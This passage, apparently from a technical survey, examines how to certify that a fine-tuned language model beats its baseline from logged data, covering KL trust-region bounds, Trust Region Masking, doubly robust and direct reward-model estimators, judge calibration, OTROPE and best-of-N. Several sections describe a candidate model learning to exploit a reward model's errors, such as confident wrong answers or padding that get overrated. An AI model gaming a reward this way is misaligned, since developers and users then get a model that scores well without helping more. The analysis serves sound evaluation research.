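The *Trust Region Masking* paper by Li and colleagues improves on step 3. KL adds up over tokens, so the KL between the two models' prefixes is at most (t − 1) · d, and by Pinsker's inequality their distance grows only with the square root of t. The resulting "Pinsker-Marginal" bound is (4/3) · T^1.5 · d, or 35.0 in the same example. Their "Mixed" bound uses the whole-response KL, K, for every position and equals 2T · √(d · K). (They average KL over the baseline's responses, which makes little difference for models this close.)

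With K = 0.01, the Mixed bound is 8.2. This value of K is an extra assumption, which means that the average token's KL is about one-fortieth of the permitted maximum. If every token were at the maximum, K would be 0.41 and the Mixed bound about 52. Li and colleagues also give a version that assumes the total variation distance is at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response, which lowers the bound to 4.1.

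They describe the result as the first "non-vacuous" guarantee of steady improvement for long responses. The conference abstract says more cautiously that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds". The cautious wording is right, because even 4.1 is four times the range of the reward.

A much simpler bound shows how loose these numbers are. As *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) explains, the total variation distance between two models' complete responses is exactly the largest difference in average reward that they can have, over all rewards between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most √(K/2), without any surrogate or reward data:

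| Bound on the surrogate's error | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens | Largest possible change in reward under the same assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 0.45 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 0.45 |
| Mixed, from KL | T | 8.2 | 0.07 |
| Mixed, from total variation | T | 4.1 | 0.05 |

The surrogate also can't be large enough to certify an improvement under these bounds. If the token ratios are close to 1, the sum of (ρ_t − 1) over a response has a variance of about 2K. The surrogate is the covariance of this sum with the reward, so it is at most about √(K/2), the same ceiling as for the true gain. At K = 0.01, certification would require a surrogate above 8.2, but the largest possible value is about 0.07.

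### What a useful bound would require

At 4,096 tokens, the Pinsker-Marginal bound keeps the error below 0.05 if no per-token KL exceeds about 1.4 × 10^−7. But K is then at most 0.0006, and the two models' average rewards can differ by at most 0.017, so the allowed error is still about three times the largest possible gain.

The bound falls below the surrogate's ceiling only when d is under about 1.7 × 10^−8. Even at the best choice of d, the bound could certify an improvement of at most about 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points.

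The classical bound does somewhat better if the developer limits v directly and the candidate's changes mostly add probability to rare tokens. The surrogate can then be as large as T · v, and the bound subtracted from it is about 2(T · v)². The difference never exceeds 1/8, and it is positive only if T · v is below one half. At 4,096 tokens, this means the candidate can move at most 0.012% of the probability after any prefix.

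A surrogate is hardly necessary when the models are this similar. At K = 0.01, the exact whole-response weights give an effective sample size of about 98% of the log. With 10,000 logged responses and a constant of 0.5 subtracted from the rewards, the standard error of the estimated gain is at most about 0.0007, so the ordinary t-test would usually detect a gain of 0.002. The exact weights become extremely large only when the models are further apart, where the surrogate's error bound is useless too.

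A small K does support a weaker certificate. If K is at most 0.01, the candidate's average reward can't be more than 0.07 below the baseline's, whatever the reward measures. That limits the damage from an update, but it doesn't show that the update helps.

### Trust Region Masking and its conditions

The masking algorithm tries to keep training inside the region where the bounds apply. For each response in a batch, it:

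1. stores the generating model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position;
2. computes the model in training's probabilities for the same positions, and from these the exact KL at each one;
3. keeps the response if the largest of these KL values is within the limit, and otherwise drops the whole response from the update;
4. divides the update by the original batch size, so that a dropped response counts as zero.

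Dropping only the offending token would not be enough, because later tokens would still follow a prefix that contains it. Li and colleagues offer approximations for systems that store only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, but the guarantee requires the exact KL.

The limit doesn't depend on length, but longer responses have more chances to exceed it. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, 66% of 4,096-token responses pass, but only 19% of 16,384-token responses do. The solutions a reasoning model loses could therefore be mostly long ones. Li and colleagues propose length-normalised scores to counter this.

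A more serious problem is that the guarantee requires the KL limit to hold after every prefix the models can reach, including those no one has sampled. Li and colleagues point out that the mask does nothing when this condition holds, because every response passes. If the condition fails, the error bound doesn't apply, and the surrogate computed from the remaining responses can be far from the full one even when the mask drops very few. They suggest monitoring the acceptance rate as a check on the condition, with 70% as a minimum.

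A low acceptance rate refutes the condition, but a high one can't establish it. Suppose that at each position the candidate gives a probability of 0.00009 to a phrase-opening token that the baseline writes once in a billion tokens, and that the candidate behaves completely differently after writing it. Until that token appears, the per-token KL stays just under 0.0001. A log of 10,000 responses with 4,096 tokens each would very probably not contain the token, in which case every response would pass. Yet about 31% of the candidate's responses would contain it, and the mask doesn't measure what follows.

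Software noise alone can also break the condition. The average per-token KL that Ma and colleagues found between two programs running Qwen3-8B is more than six times the maximum in the worked example.

Li and colleagues add a guarantee that doesn't need the condition:

true gain ≥ masked surrogate − error bound on accepted responses − rejection rate − whole-response total variation distance.

This inequality is valid but can never certify an improvement. The masked surrogate minus its error bound can't exceed the true gain on accepted responses, and that gain is at most the whole-response distance. The inequality then subtracts that distance and the rejection rate, so the result is zero or negative for any pair of models and any amount of data.

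### Other bounds from 2026

Qi and colleagues give a second bound, which replaces the worst prefix with an average and doesn't grow with T². When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it subtracts from the surrogate four times the per-token variation distance summed over an average response. The surrogate is at most that sum, so this lower bound is never positive either. It can still justify keeping the distance small during training, which is how they use it.

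Several papers take account of where in the response the models differ. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each position by the number of tokens still to come, since an early change affects more of the later prefixes. Its training method accordingly sets tighter limits at the start of a response and keeps a running budget for the drift so far. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, add up the largest distance at each position instead of multiplying the overall largest by T. If v_t is the largest distance at position t and the average κ is taken over the largest KL at each position, then for rewards between 0 and 1

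error ≤ 2 · (Σ v_t)² ≤ T² · κ.

This bound helps if the models differ at only a few known positions, but for an ordinary update it is about as large as the classical bound. In one reported run, a measure that can only understate the KL averaged about 0.0007 nats per token late in training. At that average, the KL form of the bound is at least about 700 for a 1,000-token response.

They also derive a bound from the average drift over the baseline's prefixes, which doesn't require knowing the worst prefix. But this bound counts the drift at each position once for every later token, so it is at least as large as the surrogate can be, apart from the last token's contribution.

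*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent's complete output in a turn as one action. Prefix drift then accumulates over turns instead of tokens. The first turn adds no error because both models start from the same history, so the surrogate is exact when there is only one turn. However, estimating the surrogate from logs requires the exact weight of the entire turn, so larger units reduce the error bound but bring back the exploding weights.

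### Stable training is not a certificate

The methods built on these bounds seem to make training more reliable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and found that masking kept training stable, while the standard clipping of token ratios made the instability worse. However, they limited the largest per-token KL to 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the worked example. With that limit, the Pinsker-Marginal bound at 4,096 tokens is about 2,600, even with every total variation distance capped at 1.

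Qi and colleagues explain why clipping ratios is a poor way to limit drift. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which PPO clips, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but the ratio is 0.81, which is inside a typical clipping range. Their method limits the change in probability instead. On 1,460 problems that the initial model could sometimes solve, it reached nearly perfect training rewards, while two methods without a trust region collapsed.

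They then looked for the weakest restriction that would prevent the collapse, and found it was enough to block updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. For 4,096-token responses, the classical certificate would need a limit about 4,000 times tighter, and that limit would have to hold after every prefix.

The results for FlashREINFORCE are similar. It drops a response if the average drift in the probabilities of its sampled tokens is too large. Hu and colleagues note that passing this screen doesn't bound the full KL, since probability can move between tokens that weren't sampled. After about 5,900 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on two competition mathematics benchmarks was 33.7% with the screen and 30.6% without it. A 30-billion-parameter model trained for 1,000 updates without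 the screen still reached 64.0% on three other benchmarks, close to the 64.7% and 66.5% of two screened runs. These accuracies were measured by running the trained models on the benchmarks, without using the drift bound.

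## Replacing the weights with a learned reward model

The log usually lacks the responses that the candidate would write, and neither reweighting nor a bound on the update makes up for that. But a developer can run the candidate to generate new responses and score them with a learned reward model, which takes little compute. The true reward is harder to obtain because it may require a human rater. A certified improvement test could therefore predict the true reward of new responses instead of reweighting old ones. The calculation no longer uses the weights, but they still determine how wrong the predictions can be, because the reward model was trained on the baseline's responses and is used to score the candidate's.

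### The direct estimator

The direct estimator is the average predicted reward of N fresh responses:

direct estimate = (1/N) · Σ r̂(x, y), with each y written by the candidate,

where r̂ is the learned reward model. It needs no token probabilities. With 10,000 fresh responses and predictions that have a standard deviation of 0.3, its standard error is 0.003, however long the responses are.

The danger is bias. Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response, where r is the average true reward if raters disagree. The direct estimate is too high by the candidate's average of e. Writing this as an average over the baseline's responses brings back the whole-response weight w, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a limit:

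candidate's average of e = baseline's average of w · e ≤ √(baseline's average of w²) · √(baseline's average of e²).

The last factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the baseline's responses, which a tester can estimate from a held-out part of the log. The factor before it is exp(K) under the normal approximation, where K is the whole-response KL. For a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1:

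| Whole-response KL, K | Largest possible overestimate | Largest overestimate if e is normally distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 (the whole range) | 0.45 |

The middle column is pessimistic, but a simple failure can reach it. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of the baseline's responses exactly right and gives the other 1%, which are wrong answers in a confident tone, a 1 instead of a 0. Its root-mean-square error is then 0.1. If the candidate gives such answers half the time, the direct estimate is 0.5 too high, which is almost the maximum the inequality allows, even though K is only about 1.6 nats.

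The last column assumes that e has a normal distribution with mean zero on the baseline's responses. The largest overestimate is then 0.1 · √(2K), which grows slowly with K. But a tester can't check this assumption for errors as large as the worst candidate's. At K = 10, that candidate's responses have errors about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 10,000 logged errors is usually only about 3.7 above it.

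Fine-tuning also tends to push the candidate towards responses that the reward model overrates. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) restates a standard result: if training maximises r̂ minus β times the KL from the baseline, then log w for the best policy is r̂/β plus a constant for each prompt. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.1, then at β = 0.05 that response gets a weight e² ≈ 7.4 times as large as the other's. A test that reuses the training reward model will therefore count as improvements many of the errors that the candidate has learned to exploit. A separate reward model is safer only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

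Any constant overrating by the reward model cancels if a tester compares its average on fresh responses with its average on logged ones. This is the same as adding the average logged residual, r − r̂, to the direct estimate, a method called prediction-powered inference. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that this method is unbiased only if the reward model's average error is the same on both models' responses. Otherwise, the bias is the difference between the two average errors, which is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error e.

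### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator uses the log to correct the direct estimate:

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) · Σ w · (r − r̂), over n logged responses.

If the weights are exact, the second term cancels the bias of the direct estimate on average, however bad the reward model is. If the reward model is right, the residuals average zero whatever the weights are. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the weights or the reward model is correct, which is why it is called doubly robust.

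A good reward model also reduces the noise, because the weights multiply residuals instead of whole rewards. Suppose the baseline is right half the time, so that rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the residuals have a standard deviation of only 0.2. With 10,000 logged responses at K = 2, the standard error falls from about 0.037 to 0.015 if the size of the residuals is unrelated to the weights. But the noise still grows as exp(K), so shrinking the residuals by a factor of q lets K grow by only ln q at the same precision, which is 0.9 nats here. When raters disagree, even a perfect reward model leaves residuals. If they approve each response with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, the residuals have a standard deviation of at least 0.4, and the reward model lets K grow by at most about 0.2 nats. The estimator is more useful where weights can't become large, for example when the candidate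 picks the best of a few baseline responses.

When the log is far below the exp(K) threshold, the correction mostly vanishes. Xiang and colleagues prove this for residuals that all have the same sign. If the average weight in a log is at most a and no residual is larger than C, the correction can't exceed C · a. At K = 10, the average weight in a log of 10,000 responses is usually around a quarter. If uniform overrating makes the direct estimate 0.10 too high, the correction would therefore typically lower it by only about 0.025, and at K = 100 it would leave the estimate unchanged.

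Capping the weights is unsafe here because residuals are negative wherever the reward model overrates a response, and capping shrinks these downward corrections. If the candidate has learned to give a new kind of bad answer that the reward model scores highly, a capped doubly robust estimate leaves most of the error in place, and the test can accept the candidate.

If a tester doesn't trust the reward model, the lower bound still can't exceed the earlier ceiling of about 0.23 for K = 10 and 10,000 logged responses. Any bound above that relies on an assumption about the reward model's errors.

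### One weight or two for preference pairs

Preference data make the extrapolation harder because the labels compare old responses with each other, while the test needs to compare new responses with old ones. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) stress in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that comparisons contain only relative information. That is enough for an improvement test, since the gain is a difference in scores.

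How many weights a pair needs depends on the question. As before, the candidate's win rate against the baseline needs only one. Xu and colleagues use each pair twice, once with each response in the candidate's role. Let z be 1 if the rater preferred the first response, y₁, and 0 otherwise, and let p̂ be a model's predicted probability that one response beats another. Their three estimators are averages of:

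- direct: p̂(x, y, y′), with y from the candidate and y′ from the log
- weighted: ½ · [w(y₁) · z + w(y₂) · (1 − z)]
- doubly robust: the direct term plus ½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [z − p̂(x, y₁, y₂)].

A pair whose responses have equal weights contributes nothing to the doubly robust correction, because it gives no information about the direction in which the candidate has moved. Even if p̂ is perfect, the correction has a variance of ½ · χ² · v per pair, where v is the variance of a label given the two responses. With v = 0.2 and 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the win rate is at least 0.008 at K = 1, 0.023 at K = 2 and 0.063 at K = 3.

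Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on short film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preference labels. The true win rate of their trained model over the baseline was 0.681. They replaced p̂ with random numbers, the baseline's probabilities with those of the model before fine-tuning, or both. When they replaced both, the estimator's error hardly improved beyond 800 pairs. When they replaced only one, the error was much smaller, and when they replaced neither, it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. Their theory explains this pattern, since the estimator's bias depends on the product of the errors in p̂ and in the baseline's probabilities. The theory also assumes an upper limit on the weights, but for long responses that limit is so high that the guarantee has little practical value.

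If neither side of the comparison is the baseline, as when a tester uses old pairs to compare two new candidates, both responses need a weight. If the responses are independent, the pair's weight is the product of their weights, and their KLs add. With K = 10 for each candidate, the exp(K) rule then requires about 500 million pairs, instead of the 22,000 needed when only one response is weighted.

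In an early study of this kind, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked whether old human rankings could replace a new round of human feedback. In their setting, a policy draws an ordered list of responses from a fixed set, without repeats, and raters reorder the list. The policy's value is the probability that its first response is also the raters' favourite. Every response in the list has to come from the new policy, so their weighted estimator multiplies the logged outcome by the ratio of the new and logging policies' probabilities for the entire list. Their direct estimator fits a ranking model and predicts the outcome for lists drawn from the new policy, and their doubly robust estimator combines the two.

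They also found that they could make the weights less extreme by reweighting the set of responses in the list and ignoring their order, since order doesn't affect which response a rater likes best. If the list contains every available response, both policies always produce the same set, so the weight is exactly 1.

In simulations with seven possible responses and a correct ranking model, the doubly robust estimator weighted by sets had the lowest error. When Bhargava and colleagues added noise to the features so that the ranking model was wrong, the direct estimator became worse than the weighted ones. They then tested the estimators on 500 prompts, each with seven existing responses from various language models, using Phi3's probabilities as the logging policy and Llama3's as the new policy. Weighting by sets did best for lists of more than two responses, and weighting by ordered lists did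 worst at every length. The direct estimator worked well for pairs because the true value was close to 0.5 for most prompts, so a constant guess was nearly right.

These experiments are closer to the help desk than to free text, since both models' probabilities were normalised over seven responses. The measure is also uninformative for free text. If every possible response is very unlikely, the order of two draws is practically random, so the first one is the favourite half the time whether the policy is good or bad.

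Instead of using response probabilities, Frauen and colleagues predict each preference and then correct the prediction with labelled comparisons. They divide each correction by the probability that raters compared that pair of models. If each prompt goes to one random pair out of 20 models, each correction gets a weight of 190, regardless of response length. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals based on predictions alone contained the true score in only 5% to 20% of runs, while the corrected intervals contained it in 85% to 97%. On 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts, the uncorrected intervals shrank to almost zero width. The method works only for models that raters have already compared. A new candidate's responses have no labels, so the probability in the denominator is zero.

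If users choose which model to talk to, their reasons for choosing may also affect how they judge the answers, so a difference in ratings between models in logs from ordinary use can reflect differences between their users. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such logs with a small randomised experiment and a simulator that runs candidate models on stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and the simulator together are enough to identify each model's value, and the large log only reduces the estimation error.

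### Direct scoring against reweighting on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan ran the most direct comparison of these methods on language models. Their five policies were the baseline (Llama 3.3 70B), its clone, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the baseline with a different system prompt, and an adversarial policy that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. Each policy answered all 4,961 prompts. GPT-5 graded every response, and its grades served as the true reward. A much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, acted as a judge at about a sixteenth of the cost.

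The judge's scores are not on the same scale as GPT-5's grades, so the method first calibrates them. On a labelled subset of the baseline's responses, it fits the expected grade as a non-decreasing function of the judge's score. A refined version also takes response length into account, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. Landesberg and Narayan tested 13 estimators with five sample sizes, five labelled fractions from 5% to 100%, and 50 random seeds, which makes 16,250 runs. The main results for ranking pairs of policies were:

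| Estimator | Needs fresh responses | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | No | 38.3% |
| Stabilised weights | No | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Yes | 78.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights and length | Yes | 94.1% |
| Direct, uncalibrated judge | Yes | 90.9% |
| Direct, calibrated with length | Yes | 94.4% |

Guessing would get 50%. The doubly robust method's weighted correction added only noise, so the simpler direct method, which doesn't require token probabilities, did slightly better.

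Stabilisation replaces the raw weights with a smoother set that rises or falls with the judge's score and averages 1. This raised the effective sample size from below 1% to between 82% and 95% for the three policies that differed from the baseline, but weights this close to equal barely change the average. At an effective sample size of 95%, the estimate can't differ from the baseline's average by more than about 0.22 standard deviations of the reward, so it mostly reflects the baseline's performance rather than the candidate's.

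Part of the problem was bad probabilities, as the clone's effective sample size of 26% had shown. To separate this from the lack of relevant responses, Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error that holds even with perfect probabilities. Take any set of responses to which the candidate gives probability α and the baseline gives β. Then

standard error ≥ σ · (α / √β) · √(1 + χ²) / √n,

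where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the reward of a fixed response in the set, and χ² measures how differently the two models spread their probability within it. The formula follows from the weights, which average α/β on the set, and the baseline reaches the set only βn times in n responses.

The set contains responses that are about as predictable per token under the candidate as the candidate's own, with a cut-off that gives α = 0.9. The baseline's share β was 80% for the clone, but 49% for the altered prompt, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the larger model. They estimate that this made the standard error 24 to 61 times larger, and recommend against using the log alone if β is below 70%.

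They attribute the failure mainly to how rarely the baseline visits these responses, but with α = 0.9, a β between 19% and 49% accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the increase must come from the χ² term, meaning the weights inside the set are very uneven. The policy with the altered prompt had the highest β of the three and also the largest increase, a factor of 61. A share above 70% therefore doesn't guarantee that reweighting will work, because text can be equally predictable per token under two models that rarely write the same responses.

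Calibration also matters for the confidence interval. Nominal 95% intervals from the uncalibrated judge never contained the true value in 50 runs. After calibration, intervals that treated the fitted calibration function as exact still contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. With 1,000 responses, 5% of them labelled, about 90% of the variance came from fitting that function. Adding the average residual on the labelled responses and repeating the whole fit on resampled data raised coverage to about 95%.

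Four of the ten pairs include a deliberately bad policy, which makes some of the ranking easy. The cost should still interest developers most. With 5% of responses labelled and the full set of prompts, the calibrated method ranked 99% of pairs correctly for about $4, compared with $55 for grading everything with GPT-5. But GPT-5 is itself a language model, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive judge's average grades, and two models from the same company may well share biases that human raters don't have. Landesberg and Narayan say that in practice the reference labels would typically come from human raters or later outcomes.

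### Auditing the reward model on each candidate

The direct estimate is right exactly when the reward model's average error on the candidate's responses is zero. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect true labels for about 50 to 200 of each candidate's responses and test whether the average error differs from zero. If it does, they either recalibrate the judge for that candidate or refuse to report an absolute value.

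The clone, the larger model and the altered prompt all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, which means the calibrated judge overrated its answers by almost a third of the scale. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own solutions by 0.065. Measuring root-mean-square error on the baseline's responses would not have revealed either problem.

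Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the audit uses 100 labels, so the standard error of the mean residual is 0.02. At the benchmark's strict significance level, which adjusts for testing four policies, a policy overrated by 0.03 would pass about 84% of the time. Many fine-tuning gains are no larger than 0.03. A certified test would have to put the burden of proof on the candidate by subtracting an upper confidence bound on the overrating, which is about 0.033 in this example if the measured average is zero. The guarantee then comes from true labels on fresh responses, and the reward model only reduces the noise.

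An unchanged judge can also give a biased estimate because the candidate is better than the baseline. Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and half of the baseline's answers are correct. In the log, 73% of approved answers and 22% of rejected ones are then correct, and these rates are used for calibration. If a candidate is right 70% of the time, the judge approves 65% of its answers, so the calibrated estimate is 0.65 × 0.73 + 0.35 × 0.22, or about 0.55. The estimate shows a gain of about 5 percentage points instead of 20, because the calibration rates depend on the baseline's mix of correct and wrong answers. The estimate would understate a decline in the same way.

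*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this kind of residual correction with an older method, which estimates how often the judge misclassifies correct and wrong answers. In the example, the older method gives (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.70, the true value. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the difference on 9,999 preference pairs. When the share of positive labels was 30% or 70% in the calibration data but about 51% in the test data, their method was off by 0.14, while the misclassification method stayed within 0.007. When the shares matched, however, their method's confidence intervals were nine times narrower. The misclassification method also needs the judge's error rates to stay the same. If the candidate learns to write wrong answers that the judge approves 60% of the time, and only 45% of its answers are correct, the judge approves 69% of its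 answers and the method estimates its accuracy as 0.78.

### Matching new responses to old ones

OTROPE is an attempt to keep the correction from logged responses without using whole-response weights. Xiang and colleagues convert every prompt and response into a numerical embedding. They then look for weights on the logged responses that make them resemble the fresh ones as closely as possible. Optimal transport supplies the measure of resemblance, which is the smallest total distance over which one set of weighted points has to move to become the other. The estimate is

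(1/N) · Σ r̂(fresh) + Σ v_i · (r_i − r̂_i),

where the weights v_i are non-negative and add up to 1.

Because the method can choose the weights freely, the exact solution assigns each fresh response's share of 1/N to the nearest logged response. The method therefore corrects the predicted reward of each fresh response by the reward model's error on the most similar logged one. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the matching to speed up the computation. No weight can exceed 1, so large weights can't inflate the correction, and if the reward model is accurate everywhere, poor matches do no harm.

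Replacing the weights with a learned reward model requires assuming that the model's errors depend only on the embedding and change gradually with it, so that similar responses have similar errors. The baseline must also cover the region of embeddings that the candidate uses. The assumption about errors is milder than the condition Saito and Joachims need for grouping responses, because it concerns the reward model's error and not the reward. A wrong digit in a calculation does no damage if the reward model scores the response correctly. But if it scores the response as though the digit were right, the nearest logged response is probably a correct calculation, which gives no sign of the error.

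Suppose the true reward is 0.55 for the baseline and 0.50 for the candidate. The baseline writes long answers half the time and the candidate 90% of the time, and the reward model overrates the baseline's long answers by 0.30 and short ones not at all. The candidate's long answers may resemble the baseline's, or they may contain a new kind of padding that the reward model overrates by 0.50 and that almost never occurs in the log:

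| Method | Estimate, familiar long answers | Estimate, new padding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Direct plus average logged residual | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust with exact weights | 0.50 | 0.95 in a typical log |
| OTROPE, matching long answers with long ones | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Direct plus average residual on labelled fresh responses | 0.50 | 0.50 |

OTROPE corrects the familiar error completely and part of the new one, but the padded candidate would still pass.

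Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preference data. They estimated how often a target model's responses beat those of a pool of opponents, using labels for other models' responses and a group of small judges, each with under 15 billion parameters. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena data, the average error was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.153 for DeepSeek-V3.1 as a single judge. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding errors were 0.010, 0.065 and 0.228. On RewardBench 2, the method's errors were between 0.066 and 0.103, still the lowest, but they varied a lot over the ten repetitions.

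The doubly robust estimator in this comparison had no access to token probabilities and used a classifier to estimate the weights, so the comparison shows little about how it would perform with exact weights. OTROPE's advantage also depended on the embedding. When the embedding was based only on word counts, the doubly robust estimator matched or slightly beat OTROPE in two of four settings.

The larger problem for a certificate is that these are errors of a point estimate, and the theory doesn't provide a lower confidence bound that a tester could calculate. Apart from sampling noise, the bias is at most L times the average distance between a fresh response and its match, where L is the fastest rate at which the reward model's error can change with the embedding. The distances are easy to measure, but nobody knows L for the candidate's responses without labelling some of them. More data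 helps only slowly, because one term in the proven error rate is n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labelled responses and d is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. If d is 10, halving that term takes about a thousand times as many labelled responses.

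## Candidates whose weights are bounded by construction

A developer can avoid the problem of responses missing from the log by restricting the candidate. If no response has a whole-response weight above a modest cap B, the original test works again, however long the responses are. But the cap also limits how much the candidate can improve on the baseline.

### What a cap gives and what it costs

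Weights average 1 under the baseline. If none exceeds B, their squares average at most B, so the effective sample size is at least about n/B. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) explains that the KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio, so K, the whole-response KL, is at most ln B. With B = 8 and 10,000 logged responses, the effective sample size is at least about 1,250 and K is at most 2.1 nats. Neither limit relies on the normal approximation.

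Concentration bounds become usable too, because the largest possible weighted reward is now known. With the same 10,000 responses and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.098 from the estimated gain, compared with about 3 × 10^39 in the 10% example with 1,000-token responses.

The price follows from the same formula that makes reweighting work. For non-negative rewards,

candidate's expected reward = baseline's average of w · r ≤ B · baseline's average of r.

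If the baseline succeeds 1% of the time and B is 8, the candidate succeeds at most 8% of the time, so no valid test can reliably certify a higher rate. A candidate that reaches this limit is easy to certify. A log of 10,000 responses contains about 100 successes, each with a weight of 8, so the estimated gain is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.007.

The inequality also holds for each prompt separately, so the real limit can be much tighter than the one calculated from the average success rate. If the baseline solves every problem 50% of the time, a candidate with a cap of 2 could in principle reach 100%. If the baseline instead always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its average is the same, but no cap allows an improvement.

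Larger caps require more data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the tester subtracts 0.5 from each. The contributions to the estimated gain then have a variance of at most (B − 1)/4, and a t-test at δ = 0.05 detects a gain of G about 80% of the time with 1.55 · (B − 1) / G² logged responses:

| Cap B | Largest possible K (nats) | Highest success rate if the baseline's is 1% | Highest success rate if the baseline's is 20% | Logged responses sufficient for a gain of 0.05 |
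|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 2% | 40% | 620 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 8% | 100% | 4,300 |
| 64 | 4.2 | 64% | 100% | 39,000 |
| 256 | 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 160,000 |

The last column gives the worst case, and a candidate whose weights rarely come near the cap needs fewer responses. The cap has to follow from how the candidate generates text, because checking sampled responses can miss a rare one whose weight exceeds it.

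### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling has such a cap. For each prompt, the baseline generates N responses, a scoring function such as a learned reward model ranks them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system can return a response y only if y is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N · b(y | x), so no weight can exceed N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities. If the baseline almost never produces the same response twice, the weight is very nearly

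w = N · u^(N−1),

where u is the share of the baseline's responses that score lower. With N = 8, a response with a median score has a weight of 0.06, one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8, and only the very best come close to 8. Averaging the logarithm of this weight over the returned responses gives

K ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 4.5 nats for N = 256. Several earlier papers used this formula as if it were exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. If the baseline has just two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For a certificate, an upper bound is enough.

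The variance of the weights is also modest. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a chi-squared formula that implies a mean squared weight of N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. A log of 10,000 responses therefore has an effective sample size of about 2,300 at N = 8 and 78 at N = 256.

Best-of-N can come close to the limit on gains. If the scoring function always scores correct answers above incorrect ones, best-of-8 raises a baseline success rate of 1% to 1 − 0.99^8 = 7.7%, just under the maximum of 8%.

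Two popular ways of reducing the method's computation weaken or remove the cap. Some systems choose the best of N continuations after each block of text, and Beirami and colleagues note that this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL with an N about ten times smaller. But the blocks' caps multiply, so with N = 4 and ten blocks the overall cap is 4^10, or about a million. Other developers train a new model to imitate best-of-N, so that it needs only one attempt. This model is an ordinary fine-tuned candidate whose weights have no known limit, and a certificate for best-of-N doesn't apply to it.

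### Certifying best-of-N from score ranks

Since the weight depends only on how a response ranks among the baseline's responses, a tester can estimate it without any token probabilities. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, do this for logs with one rated response per prompt:

1. The baseline generates M more responses to each logged prompt. Nobody has to rate these.
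2. The scoring function scores them all, and the tester counts the number L that score below the logged response.
3. Ignoring ties, the estimated weight is N · C(L, N−1) / C(M, N−1), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The fraction is the share of possible groups of N − 1 competitors that the logged response would beat.

For example, if N is 8 and the logged response beats 18 of 20 others, its estimated weight is 3.3. The estimate is unbiased for any M of at least N − 1 and never exceeds N. The same extra responses can be used for every value of N, but they have to come from the same model, with the same sampling settings, as the log. The estimate also avoids the rounding errors that made an exact copy of a model look different from the original. Schweisthal and colleagues use these weights in a doubly robust estimator.

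They then choose N with a version of the certified improvement test. For each N in a list such as 2, 4, 8, ..., 256, they calculate a lower confidence bound on the gain over the baseline, N = 1. The bounds hold simultaneously for the whole list, so choosing the best N doesn't invalidate them. They select the N with the highest bound if that bound is above zero, and N = 1 otherwise.

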